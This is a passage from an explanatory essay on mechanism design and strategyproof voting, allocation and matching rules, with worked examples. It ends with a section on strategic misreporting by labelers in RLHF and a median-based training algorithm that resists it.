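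The two theorems are still closely related, and Gibbard's original proof used Arrow's theorem. In the Borda example, the liar changed the collective order of A and B by moving C above B, although nobody had changed their ranking of A against B. The Borda count therefore violates independence, which is why the lie worked.

### Payments, trade, matching and shares

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply when the designer can rule out some preferences. For example, if outcomes include payments, everyone would rather pay less, and if the mechanism gives each person a flat, each may care only about their own. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont; Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite; Alvin Roth; and Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved separate impossibility theorems for settings of this kind.

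| Theorem | Assumptions | What no mechanism can combine |
|---|---|---|
| Green–Laffont (1970s) | A group makes a joint decision and can use payments. People may place any monetary value on each option, and their utility is that value plus or minus what they receive or pay. | Always choosing the option with the highest total value; strategyproofness; payments that always sum to zero |
| Myerson–Satterthwaite (1983) | One seller and one buyer negotiate over one item. Each knows only their own value for it. The values are independent and continuous, and their ranges overlap. | Trade whenever the buyer values the item more; voluntary participation; no outside subsidy |
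| Roth (1982) | Each person on one side of a market ranks possible partners on the other side, and may declare some unacceptable. | A stable matching; strategyproofness for both sides |
| Bogomolnaia–Moulin (2001) | Four or more people share an equal number of items, one each. They rank the items without ties, and the mechanism may use lotteries but not payments. | Ordinal efficiency; strategyproofness; equal treatment of equals |

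An example with two neighbours deciding whether to fell a shared tree proves the first theorem. Suppose felling it is worth either 2 or −2 to the first neighbour and either 1 or −1 to the second. Let S be the total benefit of the best decision, with S = 0 if the tree stays. Green and Laffont showed that an efficient, strategyproof mechanism must give each neighbour a utility of S plus an extra amount that depends only on the other's report. The two utilities therefore sum to 2S plus the two extra amounts. If payments sum to zero, the utilities must also sum to S, so S plus the two extra amounts must equal zero in every case. Adding this equation for the cases (2, 1) and (−2, −1) shows that 3 plus four extra amounts equals zero. Adding it for (2, −1) and (−2, 1) shows that 1 plus the same four amounts equals zero. Both cannot be true, so no efficient, strategyproof mechanism can have payments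 that always sum to zero.

Some money must therefore leave the group or come from outside. In the case (2, −1), for instance, the operator could charge the first neighbour 1 for the loss that felling the tree causes the second. If the operator passed this money to the second neighbour, she would have a reason to exaggerate her loss. If it kept the money, it would profit from disagreements among the people it serves.

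Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem is stronger in one respect, because it rules out success in any Nash equilibrium, not only in dominant strategies. In the earlier equilibrium between a seller and a buyer with values from 0 to 100, the two trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. On average they achieve about 84% of the possible gains, and no voluntary mechanism without a subsidy can do better for these values. If the seller's value is 50 and the buyer's is 60, they miss a gain of 10. The operator could make honesty a dominant strategy by charging the buyer the seller's value and paying the seller the buyer's value, but in this example it would collect 50 and pay out 60, so the subsidy would equal the whole gain from the trade.

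A designer who promises that every worthwhile trade will happen must therefore find someone to subsidize the trades or force people to take part. This applies only when the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap. If the seller's value were always below 40 and the buyer's always above 60, both would always accept a fixed price of 50.

In a matching market, an outcome is stable if no two participants would rather be with each other than with their assigned partners, and nobody would rather be unmatched. Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, are applying to employers X and Y. Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y, while X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ana. There are two stable matchings, one that gives both students their first choice and one that gives both employers theirs. If the mechanism selects the students' matching, X can claim that it would rather hire nobody than Ana. The employers' matching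 is then the only stable one under the reported preferences, and X gets Ben. If the mechanism selects the employers' matching, Ana can get X by claiming that she would rather be unmatched than work for Y. The designer has to decide which side can safely be honest, and this affects which side gets its preferred partners.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem concerns sharing without money. Suppose two tenants rank four flats in the order A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, D, C. The operator draws the tenants in random order, and each takes the best flat left. This method is strategyproof and treats identical tenants identically. Each tenant who ranks A first gets A or C with probability 5/12 each, and B or D with probability 1/12 each. Each tenant who ranks B first gets B or D with probability 5/12 each, and A or C with probability 1/12 each.

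All four would be better off if the first two swapped their chances of B and D for the others' chances of A and C. Each of the first two would then have an even chance of A or C, and each of the others an even chance of B or D. Ordinal efficiency requires that no such improvement remain. A fixed choosing order satisfies this requirement but gives identical tenants different chances. With only three tenants and three flats, the random order has all three properties.

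### When the outcome is a ranking

A hiring committee may need to rank all the applicants instead of picking one. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that there is still very little room for rules under which members cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, even though a ranking contains more information than a single winner.

The paper measures the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs of options that they order differently, and assumes that each voter wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ranking. The Kemeny rule, the best-known method, selects the ranking with the smallest total distance from all the ballots. In one of Lederer's examples, five voters rank four options, and one voter's true ranking is B, C, D, A. If she votes honestly, the result is D, A, B, C, which differs from her ranking on four pairs. If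 she swaps B and C on her ballot, the result becomes C, D, A, B, which differs from her true ranking on only three.

The main theorem concerns rules that treat all voters alike and rank X above Y whenever every voter does. No such rule is strategyproof with five or more options and an even number of voters, or with four options and a number of voters divisible by four. The abstract mentions only the condition of at least four options, which makes the result sound broader than it is. Lederer found that strategyproof rules with both properties exist for four options and either three or five voters. With three options, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof under a suitable tie-breaking rule.

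Lederer proved the base cases by computer. With five options and two voters, there are 14,400 possible pairs of ballots, each of which could produce any of 120 rankings. A program expressed the required properties as a logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in less than a minute that the formula cannot be satisfied. A human-readable version of this proof takes more than 20 pages, so a separate proof-checking program verified the whole theorem.

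The result depends on how voters compare rankings. A committee member may care far more about who comes first than about the order of the seventh and eighth applicants. If members care only about first place, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies instead. Lederer leaves open whether good strategyproof rules exist for some intermediate way of comparing rankings.

### Altruistic participants

The theorems so far assume that participants pursue their own preferences. In the preprint *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) ask whether altruists would be easier to design for. They call a rule efficient if it never selects an option when everyone prefers another. A mechanism implements a rule if its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the options the rule selects. They prove that if people may rank the options in any strict order, every rule that is both efficient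 and implementable among altruists is dictatorial.

Their altruists play a Berge equilibrium, where if any one person's message stays fixed, the others cannot jointly produce an outcome that this person would prefer. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leads to mutual restraint. If A restrains itself, B's restraint gives A a payoff of 3 instead of 0. Mutual exploitation is not a Berge equilibrium, because B could raise A's payoff from 1 to 5 by restraining itself.

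Savva and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a king-maker rule, under which one person names which of two others will decide. Suppose the king-maker ranks A, C, B, the second person ranks A, B, C, and the third ranks B, C, A. The rule then selects two options, A and B. In an equilibrium that leads to B, the king-maker's message must force B whatever the others do, because B is her last choice and the others could otherwise have given her something better. In an equilibrium that leads to A, the third person's message must force A for the same reason. But the king-maker and the third person could send these two messages together, and the mechanism cannot choose both A and B.

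Self-interested participants can operate this rule in Nash equilibrium. Savva and colleagues prove more generally that any rule implementable among the altruists they model is also implementable among self-interested people, but that some rules implementable among self-interested people are not implementable among those altruists. They call this loss an "altruism tax".

For three or more altruists, the argument behind the headline result rules out dictatorship too, so no efficient rule is implementable. Suppose the first person is the dictator. For some sets of preferences, her favourite is A and the second person ranks A last, so the second person's equilibrium message must force A. For other sets, her favourite is B and the third person ranks B last, so the third person's message must force B. These two messages conflict, as they did under the king-maker rule. The theorem therefore holds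 for three or more people only because no efficient and implementable rules exist. Savva and colleagues' claim that these rules are "precisely" the dictatorial ones is correct only for two people.

Berge equilibrium requires the same messages to be best for everyone at once. If one person chooses the option and two others have different favourites, no Berge equilibrium exists, because the person choosing cannot satisfy both. Any mechanism for three or more of these altruists therefore has, for some preferences, either an inefficient equilibrium or none. This shows that Berge equilibrium is a poor basis for a guarantee when interests conflict, but it is much weaker evidence about altruism in general.

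Most people would also use "altruist" for someone who gives some weight to others' welfare alongside their own. Savva and colleagues cite a study by Kucuksenel in which more such altruism tends to move the provision of public goods towards the efficient level. That result and several similar ones show only that some equilibrium is good, not that all are. Savva and colleagues also assume that participants know one another's preferences. Restricting those preferences can also help. For example, in one-to-one matching where everyone ranks staying single last, a mechanism can implement the set of stable matchings among these altruists.

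### Frequency, gain, difficulty and harm

A rule is manipulable if there is even one set of preferences for which one person gains by lying, so proving that a rule is manipulable doesn't show that such cases are common. If the Borda example had 300 voters on one side and 200 on the other, B would win by 700 points to 600. One false ballot would take a single point from B, and B would still win. A hundred of the 300 would have to lie before A could win. The rule is still manipulable because other sets of ballots would produce a near-tie, but a designer would need data on real preferences to know how often that happens.

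The gain from lying may also be small. Lederer measures it with an incentive ratio, the largest factor by which lying can increase a voter's utility. Utility here is the number of pairs of options that the result orders the same way as the voter's true ranking. For ten options, the ratio is between 35 and 45 under the Kemeny rule and 8 under the Minimal Compromise rule, which orders options by the lowest position that any voter gives them. It is infinite under the Borda count, because lying can sometimes help a voter whose utility from honesty is zero. These are worst-case figures, so they don't show what a typical voter would gain.

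Lying is also risky unless a voter knows the other ballots and can calculate whether the lie will work. When the three people in the original example all lied and the other two responded, the three got their last choice.

Finding a useful lie can be difficult too. Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* surveys research on whether computational difficulty could protect a voting rule. Under the Borda count, a single voter who knows the other ballots can use a simple procedure to find a successful lie whenever one exists. The voter gives first place to the option they want to win, then fills each later position with any remaining option that can go there without beating it. The problem is NP-hard for two voters acting together, so no known method is fast in every case. Under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes,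 the problem is NP-hard even for one voter.

NP-hardness is a weak protection against strategic voting. With three options, a voter has only six possible rankings to report and can check them all. NP-hardness describes the most difficult cases, which may be rare. Conitzer and Walsh report experiments in which a program often found successful lies quickly under the single transferable vote, even with hundreds of options.

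Manipulation is not always harmful. The first lie in the Borda example gave the win to A, the first choice of three people out of five, and a designer who believes in majority rule might welcome that result. Conitzer and Walsh cite authors who argue that supporters of democracy have no reason to worry about manipulation. When supporters of a minor party vote for one of the two leading candidates to avoid wasting their votes, the result may be the same as in a runoff election where everyone votes honestly.

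But Conitzer and Walsh also describe several ways manipulation can do damage. A popular option may lose because everyone expects it to lose, and the false ballots then hide how popular it was, so the same thing can happen at the next election. People who know less about how others will vote have less influence. Even if everyone manipulates equally well, they spend time and effort that they could have put to better use.

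## Mechanisms that avoid the impossibility theorems, and their price

A designer who wants honest reports and no dictator must either drop another assumption of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such as that people may rank the options in any order, or accept less honesty. If the options lie on a scale, as temperatures and tax rates do, people's preferences probably follow a pattern that the designer can use. If charging participants is acceptable, payments can make honesty worthwhile. Otherwise, the designer can draw lots, protect the incentive for honesty on only one side of a market, or rely on a population so large that a person gains almost nothing by lying.

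### The median rule

Suppose three people must agree on a number, and their ideals are 2, 5 and 9. If the operator takes the mean of their reports, the result is 5.3 when everyone is honest, but the third person can raise it to 9 by reporting 20. The median of the honest reports is 5, and it stays at 5 even if she reports 100.

The median rule is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. Someone whose ideal is above the median can change the result only by reporting a number below the median, which moves the result further from her ideal. The same argument works in reverse for someone below the median, and the person at the median already has what he wants. Groups cannot gain by lying together either.

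Preferences on a scale are not always single-peaked. Suppose a council can spend 0, 5 or 10 million on a bridge, and 5 million buys only half a bridge. One member wants to spend 10 but would rather spend nothing than 5. The other two want 0 and 5. If she reports 10, the median is 5, her last choice, so she does better by reporting 0, which makes the median 0. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes the reverse case, in which people want a polluting factory as far from home as possible. Each person then has a worst point instead of a best one, and every strategyproof rule chooses between at most two locations, the two ends of the scale.

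Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that when preferences are single-peaked, the strategyproof and Pareto efficient rules that treat n people alike are exactly those that take the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed numbers. These fixed numbers are often called phantom voters. With two phantoms at 0, reports of 2, 5 and 9 give 2, the lowest report. With both phantoms at 6, the same reports give 6.

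The designer's ethical choice is where to put the phantoms, the fixed votes added before taking the median. The plain median ignores how far the other votes are from the middle one. If two people want the whole budget to go to schools and one wants it all to go to parks, schools get everything. With phantoms at one-third and two-thirds, schools get two-thirds of the budget, which matches the share of people who voted for them. Nobody gains by lying under either version.

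### Decisions with several parts

A council that must settle several numbers could take a separate median for each. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, show that this is strategyproof when preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one issue doesn't depend on the outcome of the others. For the separable preferences they study, every strategyproof rule that chooses the voters' ideal outcome when they all share one decides each issue separately.

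Suppose three voters are choosing how many bus routes and parking spaces a council should provide, and the council adopts the median answer to each question. One voter, a commuter, wants 5 routes and 500 spaces, but she wants one more route for every 200 spaces the council fails to provide. The other two want 3 routes and 7 routes, and both want 100 spaces. The medians are 5 routes and 100 spaces. With 400 spaces missing, the commuter would prefer 7 routes, and she can get them by claiming to want 7 from the start. Border and Jordan prove that if preferences may include even slight links between issues like this one, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorial.

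Choosing each median separately can also leave everyone worse off than necessary when preferences are separable. Suppose three people each want to spend 1 million on a different project and nothing on the other two. The median for every project is 0, so none is funded. If dissatisfaction is the sum of the squared gaps between the outcome and a person's ideal, spending a third of a million on each project would reduce each person's dissatisfaction from 1 to 2/3.

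If the three people are dividing a fixed budget, the medians can't be the outcome, because they add up to 0% instead of 100%. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) solves this with phantoms that move. In one version, the operator places four phantoms for each project at 0, x/3, 2x/3 and x, and raises x until the medians add up to 100%. Here each project has reports of 100%, 0% and 0%, so its median, counting the phantoms, is x/3. The process stops when x reaches 100%, and each project gets a third of the budget.

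Freeman and colleagues prove that all mechanisms in this family are strategyproof if people judge a budget by adding up how many percentage points each item is from their ideal. This assumes that a person considers a ten-point shortfall for hospitals as bad as a ten-point shortfall for parks. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that the proof fails if preferences are merely single-peaked.

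The designer must also choose between Pareto efficiency and proportional shares, because no mechanism in the family always delivers both. The only Pareto-efficient one minimises the total distance from people's ideals. If 100 voters want the whole budget spent on one project and 99 want it all spent on another, this mechanism gives the first project everything and the second nothing. The total distance is then 198, measured in whole budgets. A proportional split would give the first project 50.3% and increase the total distance by half a percent, to about 199.

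### Payments

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism uses payments to make honesty a dominant strategy. Each participant reports how much money each option is worth to them. The operator picks the option with the highest total and charges each participant the amount by which their presence reduces the total value the others receive.

Suppose three households are choosing a shared facility.

| | Garden | Library | Pool |
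|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Household 2 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Household 3 | 0 | 30 | 35 |
| **Total** | 60 | 70 | **85** |

The pool wins. Without Household 1, the library would have won, and the other two would have received 70 instead of the 65 they get from the pool. Household 1 therefore pays the difference, 5. Without Household 2, the garden would have won, and the others would have received 60 instead of 55, so Household 2 also pays 5. By the same calculation, Household 3 pays 10.

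Household 1 would have preferred the garden, and could get it by claiming to value it at 86. But it would then pay 70, the value that the others lose. Since the garden is worth only 60 to it, lying would leave it with 60 − 70 = −10, compared with 20 − 5 = 15 if it reports honestly.

In general, a household's final benefit is its own true value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported values for that option, minus an amount that its own report cannot affect. The household therefore wants the operator to maximise the sum of its own true value and the others' reports, which the operator does if the household reports honestly.

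The proof assumes that a household's benefit equals its value minus its payment, so it fails for a household that cannot afford to pay what an option is worth to it. It also assumes that households act alone. If Households 2 and 3 each claim that the pool is worth 100, the pool still wins, but no single household changes the result, so nobody pays anything. Green and Laffont's theorem also implies that the operator has to keep the 20 it collects or spend it outside the group.

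### Willingness to pay and need

When there is a single item, the VCG mechanism gives it to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a family facing eviction would pay £300 a month for a flat and a well-off couple would pay £500. The couple gets the flat and pays £300. But £300 may be half of what the family has left after buying food, while £500 may be a twentieth of what the couple has left. The mechanism maximises total welfare measured in money, so it gives a pound the same weight whoever pays it.

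In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) ask when a designer who cares about inequality should depart from market prices. The designer can see some facts about people, such as their income bracket, and can learn what they would pay, but cannot see how much an extra pound would benefit each of them. Rationing helps when a low willingness to pay is strong evidence of hardship.

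For example, suppose there are 120 identical flats and 200 households. Half the households would pay up to 10 for a flat, and the other half up to 4. At the market-clearing price of 4, every household in the first half gets a flat and gains 6, while the second half gains nothing. The operator could instead sell guaranteed flats for 7.90 and give away the remaining 20 by lottery among households that don't buy one. The first half still buys, because a one-in-five chance of a free flat is worth less to them than the 2.10 they gain from a purchase. The second half enters the lottery and gains 0.80 on average. If the operator shares its revenue equally among all 200 households under both schemes, switching from the market price to the lottery scheme raises the second half's average gain from 2.40 to 4.75 and lowers the first half's from 8.40 to 6.05.

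This is an improvement only if the second half is poorer. If those households just like their present homes, the operator has taken money from people who need a flat and given it to people who don't. Akbarpour and colleagues conclude that markets remain best in many and perhaps most settings, including those where tastes explain most of the variation in what people would pay, or where the revenue can fund something more valuable. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, similarly found that prices do better at getting a scarce good to those who need it most when needs vary widely or incomes are fairly equal, while rationing does better when needs are similar or incomes are unequal. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) points out that the argument for rationing assumes the government cannot simply send money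 to the people it wants to help.

Designers cannot use prices at all for some goods. Almost every country bans the sale of organs, and state schools do not sell places. One common justification is that a person's claim to a kidney or an education should not depend on wealth. Another, specific to organs, is that a market would put pressure on poor people to sell. Both concern stakeholders and rights that adding up monetary values leaves out. Designers have found some ways to work within these bans. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2023) describes his part in setting up kidney exchange in New England, where patients with willing but incompatible donors can swap donors.

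A designer can also ask people to give up something other than money. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) considers offering applicants for affordable housing a larger total allocation if they give up their choice of home. An applicant might choose between a 30% chance of a particular flat and a 50% chance of whichever flat comes up. This directs homes to those in greatest need if they are also the least selective, as a family facing eviction may be. But the same offer works against a disabled applicant who has great need and can live in only a few of the flats.

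### Lotteries

Random dictatorship needs no payments and no restrictions on preferences. The operator draws one ballot at random, and that ballot alone decides the outcome, so nobody can do better than to name their true favourite. The rule is fair before the draw because everyone has the same chance of deciding.

It can still produce a result that almost everyone dislikes. If 99 people out of 100 rank C last and one ranks it first, C wins with 1% probability. A group that used the rule for a decision like this every day would have about a 97% chance of choosing C at least once in a year.

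The obvious remedy, excluding options with very little support, brings back the incentive to lie. Suppose 60 people put A first, 36 put B first and 4 put C first. The operator excludes any option with fewer than five first choices and counts those ballots for their second choice, which is A. The chances are then 64% for A and 36% for B. One of B's supporters values B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0, so an honest vote has an expected value of 3.6 for her. If she puts C first instead, C reaches the threshold and the chances become 60% for A, 35% for B and 5% for C, which raises her expected value to 3.95.

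Random serial dictatorship extends this by putting everyone in a random order. The first person narrows the options to those they like best, the second narrows what is left in the same way, and so on. The earlier example with four tenants used this method to allocate flats, with each tenant caring only about their own. A tenant's report cannot change her place in the order, and an honest report gets her the flat she likes best among those left at her turn. But the resulting probabilities can be inefficient, as they were for those four, and the method ignores need. If ten tenants all want the only ground-floor flat and one of them uses a wheelchair, she has a 10% chance of getting it.

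### Deferred acceptance

A school system can take need into account by giving priority to some students, such as those with a disability or a sibling at the school. Student-proposing deferred acceptance uses these priorities and makes reporting their true preferences a dominant strategy for students. Students apply to schools in order of preference. In each round, every school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. Admissions become final only when no rejected student has another school to apply to.

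Suppose three schools, Hill, Lake and Mill, have one place each. Maya ranks them Lake, Hill, Mill. Noor and Omar both rank them Hill, Lake, Mill. Hill's priority order is Maya, Omar, Noor. Lake's is Noor, Maya, Omar. Mill's order doesn't affect the result.

| Round | New applications | Hill keeps | Lake keeps | Mill keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya to Lake; Noor and Omar to Hill | Omar | Maya | – |
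| 2 | Noor to Lake | Omar | Noor | – |
| 3 | Maya to Hill | Maya | Noor | – |
| 4 | Omar to Lake | Maya | Noor | – |
| 5 | Omar to Mill | Maya | Noor | Omar |

Noor lost nothing by trying Hill first, because Maya's place at Lake was still provisional when Noor applied there. If first-round places had been final, Maya would have kept Lake and Noor would have ended up at Mill, so Noor would have done better to claim that Lake was her first choice. Provisional places remove the benefit of that lie, but a full proof has to show that no other lie would help either.

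Roth's theorem implies that the guarantee can cover only students. This limit does no harm if the law fixes the schools' priorities, but a school that sets its own could gain by misstating them. The guarantee also requires that students be free to list every school they would accept. If the form had room for only two schools and Omar honestly listed Hill and Lake, he would get no place.

The result respects priorities, meaning that no student prefers a school that has admitted someone with lower priority there. Sönmez calls the method the student-optimal stable mechanism, because no student would prefer any other matching that respects priorities. But the result may not be Pareto efficient for the students. If Maya and Noor swapped places, each would be at her first choice and Omar would still be at Mill. The mechanism does not allow the swap because Omar prefers Hill to Mill and has higher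 priority at Hill than Noor, who would be admitted there.

Another strategyproof method, top trading cycles, makes the swap. Each student points to their favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. Maya points to Lake, Lake to Noor, Noor to Hill and Hill to Maya. This forms a loop, so Maya gets Lake and Noor gets Hill, and the procedure repeats with whoever is left. The outcome is Pareto efficient for students, but Omar can complain that Hill admitted Noor, who had lower priority there than he did.

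The choice between the two methods depends on what the priorities are for. If Omar outranks Noor because of a random tie-break, it is hard to justify keeping two pupils out of their favourite schools to protect his position. If he outranks her because only Hill has the lift he needs, his complaint is serious. Neither method makes the priorities fair. Where priority depends on distance, for example, richer parents can buy a house near the school they want.

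### Approximate strategyproofness

A designer with many participants may settle for a rule under which they can gain very little by lying. A mechanism is ε-strategyproof if no participant can gain more than ε by lying, whatever the others report. Suppose n people each report a number from 0 to 100, the operator takes the mean, and each person's loss is the distance between the mean and their ideal number. One report can move the mean by at most 100/n, so with 1,000 people the rule is ε-strategyproof for ε = 0.1.

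Misreporting can change the outcome a lot even when each person gains little from it. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 people have an ideal of 60 and the other 300 have an ideal of 20. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 48. In one Nash equilibrium, the 300 all report 0 and the 700 exaggerate until the mean is 60. Together, the misreports move the mean by 12, although no single report can change it by more than 0.1.

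Many rules don't meet this definition at any population size. In a plurality election, one ballot can change the winner if the others are tied, however many there are. A weaker condition, strategyproofness in the large, averages over the other participants' reports, treating them as independent draws from a probability distribution that gives every possible report a positive chance. For each such distribution and each ε above 0, there must be a population size beyond which no one can expect to gain more than ε by lying. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) calls this a practical criterion for large markets.

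Whether the expected gain from strategic voting shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows is a poor test of a voting rule. If two leading candidates are equally popular, the chance that the other voters split exactly evenly between them is about 8% with 100 voters and 0.08% with a million. The expected gain from switching from a hopeless third candidate to one of the leaders therefore shrinks towards zero, and the election passes the test, even though supporters of minor parties often switch anyway.

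"Large" must therefore mean a specific number of participants for a specific ε, together with an assumption about what people know of one another's reports. The designer should count only those who compete for the same thing. A city may have 50,000 pupils, but if six of them apply for four places on a music course, each one's report can matter a lot to the other five. The participants must also be independent, because an organisation that controls 400 of the 1,000 reports in the earlier example can move the mean by up to 40.

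### Choosing a mechanism

A designer can use the second column of this table to rule out mechanisms whose conditions the decision doesn't meet, then compare the drawbacks of the rest.

| Mechanism | Conditions | Who can safely be honest | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, with or without phantoms | One agreed scale; single-peaked preferences | Everyone, even against groups | Ignores how strongly people feel |
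| Separate medians | Several issues; separable preferences | Everyone | May choose something that everyone likes less than an alternative |
| Moving phantoms | One budget to divide; people judge it by total distance from their ideal | Everyone | Either a bare majority can take everything or the result may be inefficient |
| VCG | Payments are acceptable and affordable; no collusion | Everyone who acts alone | Favours the wealthy; money leaves the group |
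| Random dictatorship | A bad result is tolerable | Everyone | One person can impose an outcome that all the others rank last |
| Random serial dictatorship | Items to share; no one has a stronger claim | Everyone | Ignores need; chances may be inefficient |
| Deferred acceptance | Fixed priorities that the designer must respect; unlimited lists | Students | Blocks some swaps that would harm no student |
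| Top trading cycles | Fixed priorities that may give way; unlimited lists | Students | Some students lose places to others with lower priority |
| Approximately strategyproof rule | Many small, independent participants | Everyone, to within ε | Many small lies can add up to a large change |

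## Systems trained on people's stated preferences

Developers often train chatbots and other AI systems on people's judgements. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer in each pair. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which can score any output and tends to give higher scores to the kind people prefer. The developer then trains the system to produce high-scoring outputs, usually while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. The trained system follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input.

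RLHF is a mechanism, and the labelers are its participants. A labeler paid by the hour may not care what the final policy does. But one who wants a chatbot to favour a political view, or a food charity's software to favour her own district, may gain by misreporting her preferences.

### One labeler's exaggeration

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models labelers who care about the final policy. Each output has a list of measurable features, and each labeler has a private weight for each feature. A labeler's reward from an output is the weighted sum of its features.

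Labelers reveal these weights only through their choices. If the first output gives a labeler D more reward than the second, the model assumes that she picks the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D)). This probability rises from 73% when D is 1 to 98% when D is 4, so the software infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. A labeler can therefore exaggerate her preferences by answering as someone with larger weights would.

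Suppose five labelers are training a chatbot that can give one of two answers.

| | Accuracy | Product mentions | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

Four labelers value only accuracy and a fifth values only product mentions, each with a weight of 1. If the software adds up their rewards, A scores 39.6 and B scores 0.1. But if the software accepts weights of up to 4, the fifth labeler can claim a weight of 4 on bullet points, which no labeler values. B then scores 40 on the reported weights and wins. The true total reward falls from 39.6 to 0.1, and the fifth labeler gains only 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example like this to prove that one strategic labeler can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad.

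The lie works because the liar reports the largest weight allowed, while the other labelers' true weights are far below it. If the software rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, B would score only 10 and A would win. But rescaling would remove information about how strongly people feel, and some lies would still work. In another example from the same paper, answer A has features (½, ½) and answer B has (¾, 0). One labeler cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second, so A wins by 1 to ¾. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, B wins by ¾ to ½. After rescaling, B still wins by 0.53 to 0.50.

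### The cost of strategyproof training

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof training method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. If the best possible average reward is close to 1, the loss is at least (k − 1)/k, or 0.8 with five labelers.

The proof gives every output its own feature, so labelers can rank the outputs in any order. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that a strategyproof method without randomness either has a dictator or can only choose between two outputs. Suppose one of five labelers is the dictator and values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, for a total value of 1, when B would have given 4.99. A method that can choose only two outputs does badly when nobody wants either.

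Collecting more comparisons doesn't prevent the loss, which would occur even if the software had everyone's exact reported weights. However, the bound describes the worst case. It is also no worse than what random dictatorship achieves when no reward is negative, since random dictatorship gives each labeler at least a 1/k chance of getting their favourite output.

Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so a theorem about deterministic methods doesn't cover them. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the proof in an appendix by citing Gibbard's work on lotteries. They describe every strategyproof lottery as a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options. But Gibbard's theorem also allows rules that use only one person's ballot without always choosing that person's favourite. For example, the operator could draw a labeler at random and toss a coin to choose between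 her top two outputs. Kleine Buening and colleagues test the bound on a case where all the labelers have different favourites but share a second choice that is almost as good. With five labelers, the coin-toss rule gets about 60% of the best welfare, not 20%.

The coin-toss rule falls to 20% if the shared output is everyone's third choice and all three are almost equally good, so the bound may still be true. But the proof has another gap, because Gibbard's theorem applies when honesty is best for every strength of preference that fits a person's ranking, and the appendix considers only one set of strengths for each ranking. Its argument establishes the bound only for deterministic policies.

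### The median algorithm

To get around the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the set of policies and accept approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. For each labeler, find the weights that make their answers most likely. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Put a margin of error around each labeler's estimate.
3. Take the median weight on each feature, for every combination of weights within the margins.
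4. Score each policy by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The algorithm assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently, so that the possible combinations form a box. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if negative. As under the ordinary median rule, exaggeration doesn't help, and honesty would be a dominant strategy if the software knew the reported weights exactly.

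A labeler can manipulate the median by misreporting her weights if the available policies don't form a box, meaning that the choice on one feature limits the choice on another. Suppose a chatbot can be accurate or brief, but not both, and three labelers give accuracy and brevity weights of (6, 4), (2, 8) and (10, 7). The median weight is 6 for accuracy and 7 for brevity, so the policy is brief. The first labeler prefers accuracy, and she can get it by reporting (12, 4), which raises the median for accuracy to 10. The commuter caused the same problem by linking bus routes to parking spaces.

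Even with the box, the software has to estimate weights from a limited number of comparisons, and an error could change the sign of a median. A labeler can therefore gain a little by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound this gain, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Four times as many comparisons would halve the bound. The factor κ is larger when a labeler's comparisons give little information about some of the possible policies. It must account for every policy, not only the best one, because a lie could lead the software to choose any of them.

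They also bound the welfare loss by two terms, √(d/k) and k√(d/n), the second multiplied by a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and the second from errors in the estimates. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. Going from 5 labelers to 50 makes the second term ten times as large, and fully offsetting that increase takes a hundred times as many comparisons from each labeler.

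The first term is correct only if the median weight approaches the mean as the number of labelers grows, which is true for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. Suppose 60% of labelers have a weight of 1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of −4. The median is 1 and the mean is −1, so the algorithm will maximise a feature that lowers average welfare, however many labelers it has. So the claim that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy needs a further assumption, such as symmetry.

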